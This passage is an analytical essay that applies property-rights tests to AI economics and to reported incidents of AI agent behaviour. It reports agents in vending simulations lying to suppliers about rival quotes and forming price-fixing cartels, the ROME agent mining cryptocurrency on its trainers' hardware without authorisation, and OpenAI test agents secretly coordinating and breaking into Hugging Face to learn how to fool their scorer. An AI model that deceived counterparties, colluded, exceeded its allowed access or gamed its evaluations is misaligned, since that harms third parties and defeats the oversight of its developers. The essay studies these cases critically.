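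No one here counts as a victim under Bastiat's or Rothbard's tests, but the workers have lost a third of their pay and most of their influence over the government. The rulers Tilly described made concessions when their subjects resisted taxes and conscription. A government that can raise its money from machines, and perhaps fight with them, has less reason to make concessions.

The assumption that wages will fall may be wrong. Salib and Goldstein point out that when some goods become much cheaper, people often spend a larger share of their income on what remains slow and expensive to produce. Farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy in the twentieth century because they became more efficient. If people still want human nurses, teachers and musicians, wages might make up a growing share of the town's income.

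A more common reply is that people will own the machines and live on the profits. That helps only shareholders, and somebody has to enforce their claims. If AI systems do most of the work of the courts, police and army, shareholders will depend on those systems to uphold titles that the systems could ignore. AIs might have their own reasons to uphold them. Each generation of AI will become obsolete, so a rule that allowed the strong to rob the obsolete would eventually threaten all of them. But they could also adopt a rule that protected only AIs, much as English law protected landlords' estates while Parliament was enclosing commons that villagers had used for centuries.

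### Can people reverse lawful gains?

A defender of trade may accept all this and still prefer trade to seizure, because people can correct an outcome reached lawfully. Voters can tax AI companies more heavily, break them up or change what AIs may own, but after a successful seizure there may be no legislature left to pass such laws.

Salib and Goldstein add that property makes an AI easier to govern, because courts can fine a system that has money and bar it from markets it profits from. They would forbid AIs from investing in weapons or political influence and from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and would require them to report how they use their computing power. A forbidden upgrade may do no immediate harm, so they would base the penalty on how much closer it brought the AI to being ungovernable.

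This advantage is real, but it comes from the institutions that do the correcting, and honest trade does not guarantee that they survive. A court can make a burglar return silver he took by force the next morning, but a company that has lawfully bought most of a country's power stations may be much harder to dislodge. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that the best argument against granting AIs rights too early is that those rights might be very hard to take back once AIs were part of everyday life.

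The town in the example could raise its tax on machines without much trouble while wages supplied most of its revenue. Once 96 per cent of the revenue comes from the machines' owners, they can threaten to move the machines to another town, and the council has to decide whether it can risk losing that revenue.

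## AI agents that trade, cheat and take, 2024 to 2026

The machines in those arguments were mostly imaginary. Since 2024, companies and researchers have given real AI agents money to spend, rivals to compete with and computers to work on, and some have published what happened. An AI agent here is a program in which a language model chooses each action, such as sending an email or running code.

We can apply the same four tests to these records as to a burglary: force or fraud, return, consent and output. But an agent acts for a principal, so we must also ask whether the principal authorised the act. A shop assistant who cheats a customer on his employer's orders and one who takes money from the till have both taken something, but the customer has reason to complain in the first case and the employer in the second.

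### Shopkeepers and cartels

For about a month in 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in its San Francisco office. According to *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic told the model that it owned a vending machine and that its task was to generate profits. The model had something like possession of the shop, because it could decide what to stock and what to charge, but it had no title.

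The shop's ordinary sales pass all four tests. When a sale left anyone worse off, it was the shop. Anthropic later recalled that staff had goaded the agent into selling things, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The buyers paid the price the agent accepted, but the agent was giving away somebody else's money after being told to make a profit. A human shop assistant who lets his friends talk him into discounts does much the same. His employer may dismiss him, but would have trouble arguing that the friends stole from the shop.

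The shop did better with newer models and made a profit in its second phase, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, although people continued to manipulate the agent. By then Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, had put seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with sales of more than $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

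The harder cases come from Andon Labs' simulation Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and haggles with suppliers who may try to cheat it. The agent starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance, according to the technology site TechFeed. In a competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

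Several of Anthropic's models invented offers from other suppliers to get a lower price. Inc. reports this about Claude Opus 4.6, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* about Claude Fable 5, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* about Claude Opus 5. The lie works by changing what the supplier believes about the agent's threat point. Suppose a supplier could go as low as $1.00 a bottle, and the agent's best real alternative is to pay $2.00 elsewhere. If they split the difference, the price is $1.50, but if the supplier believes the agent has a rival quote of $1.60, the price falls to $1.30.

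The supplier still agrees to the sale and makes a profit, so only the fraud test detects the missing twenty cents. A genuine quote of $1.60 would have lowered the price just as much, so nobody can tell from the price alone that anything was taken. Bastiat's broader definition of plunder, which covered fraud that distorts an exchange, fits the case well.

Price-fixing gives nearly the opposite result. Inc. quotes a message in which Opus 4.6 invited a rival to join it and a third agent in charging $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3.00 for water. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water did rise to $3.00. Unlike Bastiat's monopolists, these agents needed no force. Nobody threatened the rivals or lied to the customers, and each customer who paid got a drink. The arrangement fails only the output test, because some people who would have bought water at a lower price will go without.

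American law treats price-fixing agreements as crimes. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that they could violate the Sherman Act, the main statute on the subject, but later proposed similar arrangements.

The results are stranger when one conspirator cheats the others. According to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that three agents, all buying drinks at $1.50, sell none for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose customers want 300 bottles and always go to the cheapest machine. If all three agents kept to $2.15, each would sell 100 bottles and earn $65. At $2.14, Sol could sell all 300 and earn $192.

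Sol's deception resembles fraud, but its rivals lost only sales they had hoped to make under a deal that an American court would refuse to enforce, and the customers saved a cent. If Sol had charged $2.14 without promising anything, economists would call it competition. The lie matters because it persuaded the rivals to keep their prices up, but neither rival owned the customers Sol took.

It isn't clear that cheating earns agents more money. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke eleven truces, against two for the GPT model and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But Sol finished the July round slightly ahead of Opus 5, with about $7,400 to $7,000, according to TechFeed. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model won with clean tactics against a rival that lied to suppliers and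 denied refunds. Its source was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had an interest in the result. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier deception in Claude Opus 4.8, which also made less money than its predecessors.

These models all had roughly the same goal, but some pursued it much more honestly than others. Knowing that money would help a model reach its goal is therefore not enough to predict that it will commit fraud, just as Omohundro's argument that resources are useful was not enough to predict theft.

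Fable 5 went back to some of the old tactics. According to Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of twelve runs of other business simulations. It also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The competitor would be in a position like that of the labourer who can get work from only one landowner. If he buys willingly at a fair price, the plan passes all four tests, even though its purpose is to make him accept worse terms later.

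BusinessDay reports that the testers told Opus 4.6 to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after one year. Between the agent and its principal, that instruction could be read as permission for almost anything that makes money. It doesn't affect what the agent owed the supplier, because a firm cannot waive someone else's claim to an honest answer.

No real supplier lost money in the simulation. An agent might behave better with real people, or worse if it learned that nobody was checking. The simulation is good evidence that these models can produce such schemes without anyone suggesting them, but weaker evidence of how often they would do so in a real shop.

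### Mining on someone else's hardware

In the shop simulation, the principal benefits when the agent lies, but the agent ROME cost its principal money. A team working on Alibaba's cloud servers used reinforcement learning to train ROME to do programming tasks. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many courses of action and training strengthens the ones that score well.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how a firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete to earn new digital coins. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred, and the researchers matched the firewall's timestamps to training episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions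 itself. It had also opened an unauthorised connection to a machine outside the company's network.

No task prompt included a request for mining, and no task required it. The team wrote that the mining diverted computing power from training, raised costs and created legal risks.

The agent's mining is very like embezzlement, because the team had given it the hardware to use and it used the hardware for something else. The test of force or fraud is hard to apply here, since an embezzler already has the money and may not need to break in or lie. The other questions are easier, as the company did not consent to the mining or authorise it, and received nothing for the computing time.

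The output test gives a clear result for the training and a less clear one for the coins. In most mined currencies, a miner's chance of earning the next batch of coins roughly equals his share of all the computing power in use. This is the contest function with m equal to 1, which also divided the grain between the two armed neighbours. An extra miner mostly gains what other miners lose, although mining also helps protect the currency's records from tampering.

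The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect, which recalls the argument that almost any goal requires resources. The incident only partly supports that argument. Coins would not have helped the agent finish a programming task, and the team doesn't report that it spent any or say who would have received them. The agent took computing power without permission, but we don't know that it was accumulating wealth for any purpose. The team investigated its own system, so the account would be stronger if outsiders had examined the logs.

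### When software pays out

Alibaba's title to its servers was never in doubt, but title is harder to establish when people put their money under a program's control and someone else finds a way to make the program release it.

Smart contracts are programs that hold digital money and pay it out automatically when certain conditions are met, without a person reviewing the payment. Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts. In 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of its token, MNGO, which made his position on the platform look much more valuable. He then borrowed against that position and withdrew about $110 million of other people's deposits. No AI was involved, but an AI agent with an account could make the same trades.

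A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated two of the convictions and acquitted him on the third charge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

Much of the ruling was about where the case could be tried. Prosecutors must bring a case in a district where an essential part of the crime took place. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors relied on a contractor with staff in Manhattan who had helped to spot the manipulation, and on an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried and failed to withdraw his tokens. The judge held that neither connection was part of Eisenberg's own conduct. For the two vacated convictions, the ruling left open whether he had committed a crime, and prosecutors could consider another trial.

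The acquittal on the wire fraud charge is more relevant to taking. Besides the problem of location, the judge found that the evidence did not support the jury's conclusion that Eisenberg had made false representations to Mango Markets. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) infers from the decision that the way a platform works can define what its users may expect of one another. The firm adds that the judge did not apply this reasoning to other trading platforms, where Eisenberg had moved the price, and instead assessed that conduct by its effect on the wider market.

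Nobody used force. Whether there was fraud depends on whether we look only at Mango Markets or also at the other exchanges. In return, the depositors got a claim on collateral that was worth far less once the price fell back.

The hardest question is whether the depositors consented to what Eisenberg did. They had agreed to let the software lend their money to anyone who met its conditions, and he met them. One might compare him with a chess player who exploits an opponent's oversight, or with a man who discovers that a vending machine will release its whole stock for a single coin. The machine's owner set it up to accept coins, but most people would not say that he had agreed to sell everything in it for one.

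Smart contracts automate enforcement, but this dispute is about who has title to the money. If meeting the software's conditions always made a withdrawal rightful, whoever managed to get the money out would own it. Hume rejected a similar rule for established societies. But if depositors keep some claim that is not written into the software, someone has to say what that claim is, and borrowers may not know about it in advance.

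### Breaking in to learn about a test

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site people use to store and share AI models and data. OpenAI then let three people from outside the company spend six days at its offices examining the records. Two were staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

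Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a test of computer-security skills in which each agent had to capture a hidden string of characters by exploiting a specific software flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face.

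Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without exploiting the flaw. They did not just submit the strings, because they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how this scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have got full marks with the ones they already had.

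The agents took production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Record reports that Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

Hugging Face did not consent, received nothing in return and had to spend time repairing the damage. An intrusion into a computer need not involve force against a person, but breaking into a locked system is close enough to burglary that it should count under the first test. Unlike in an ordinary burglary, the owner still had everything afterwards, because the agents copied the files. But Hugging Face lost the ability to keep others out, which a property right is supposed to give an owner.

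The agents also had little interest in what they took as a form of wealth. One of the main coordinators seems to have lost interest in the attack once other agents found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test. This fits the usual account of power-seeking, since the agents wanted access mainly as a means to pass the test. Hundreds of them still entered another company's servers in pursuit of that modest goal.

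The investigators had good evidence about motives in about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' recorded reasoning. These were far more than they could read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5 per cent of the attackers had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues warn that the analysis may therefore be too charitable, and that they cannot rule out deliberate deception.

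OpenAI had not authorised the attack. The instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one target, and the investigators found that agents had identified the attack as out of scope. But according to Axios, OpenAI also discovered that models had sometimes received positive rewards in training after using methods their developers had not intended. Similarly, an employer who forbids bribery but pays a bonus on every contract won with a bribe has not authorised the bribes, but he has taught his staff that bribery is rewarded, and the people who lose the contracts may reasonably blame him as well.

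### Simulated societies and an unplanned one

In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Gordon Dai and colleagues placed language-model agents in a simulated world where they could farm, trade or rob one another. The agents were in conflict at first, but later accepted an absolute sovereign and lived in a peaceful commonwealth, much as Hobbes had described.

This is a neat result, but it is weak evidence about how states arise. The researchers designed the world to explore Hobbes's theory, and language models are trained on a lot of text about Hobbes, so the agents may have been repeating his account from their training data.

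Such a world also does not test the distinction between production and expropriation very severely, because its designers have already decided who owns what. The program records who holds each piece of land and includes robbery as one of the available actions, so the tests can easily identify robberies. No agent disputes a holding by claiming that its family farmed the land first.

The OpenAI agents formed a society that nobody had designed on the message board they set up. Wijk and colleagues report that agents working on shared tools began using labels such as "owner", "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with each other's work. They later developed a way to sign messages to prevent impersonation. These rules look like a rough version of Hume's convention about possessions, although they sometimes failed and the agents came into conflict.

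Some agents also risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help only the other agents, which is more generous than Hume's convention requires. They did not show Hugging Face the same restraint, and the tools and computers they labelled did not belong to them. Members of a gang can respect one another's shares of the loot, so a settled rule among holders does not show that any of them has good title against an outsider.

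### The verdicts

| Case | Force or fraud? | Something in return? | Holder's consent? | Effect on output | Principal's authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sale in the shop | No | Yes | Yes | Up | Yes |
| Invented quote to a supplier | Fraud | Yes, but less | Yes, on false information | None, if the sale would have happened anyway | Arguably |
| Agreement to fix prices | No | Yes | Yes | Down | Arguably |
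| Secretly undercutting the agreed price | Fraud on rivals | Yes, to customers | Yes, from customers | Up, if more people buy | Arguably |
| Planned dependence of a competitor | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Arguably |
| ROME's mining | Unclear | No | No | Down | No |
| Mango Markets | Disputed | Little | Disputed | None | Not applicable, since the trader acted for himself |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | No | No | Down | No |
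| Robbery in a simulated society | Force | No | No | None or down | Not applicable |

The tests clearly classify the ordinary sale, the break-in and the simulated robbery. ROME is almost as clear, and the only doubt is whether embezzlement requires fraud. In all four cases, nobody seriously disputes who had the right to the goods, servers or fields before the agent acted.

The tests give different results for the invented quote and the price-fixing agreement, even though ownership is just as clear. The supplier owns the bottles until he sells them, and the customer owns her money until she spends it. The results differ because of the behaviour itself, since a lie can leave both sides better off than no sale, while an honest agreement among sellers can reduce trade. We could make the tests agree by declaring that customers have a right to the competitive price, but then the new right would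 decide the case and the test results would simply follow from it.

The Mango Markets case divides them for another reason. People who knew every trade Eisenberg made could still disagree about whether he expropriated the money, because they could disagree about what depositors were entitled to after handing their funds to the software.

Asking whether an agent had authority to act shows who else may complain. ROME's principal was a victim, whereas a lying shopkeeper's principal stands to profit from the lie. The answer could also change with the law. If AIs had the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, an agent might earn computing time by honest work and spend it on mining. It would run the same calculations on the same kind of machine, but the former owner of the computing time would have lost nothing.

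Fable 5's plan for its competitor would be harder to fault under any of these rules, because it needed only a willing customer. Andon Labs still cited it as an example of power-seeking.
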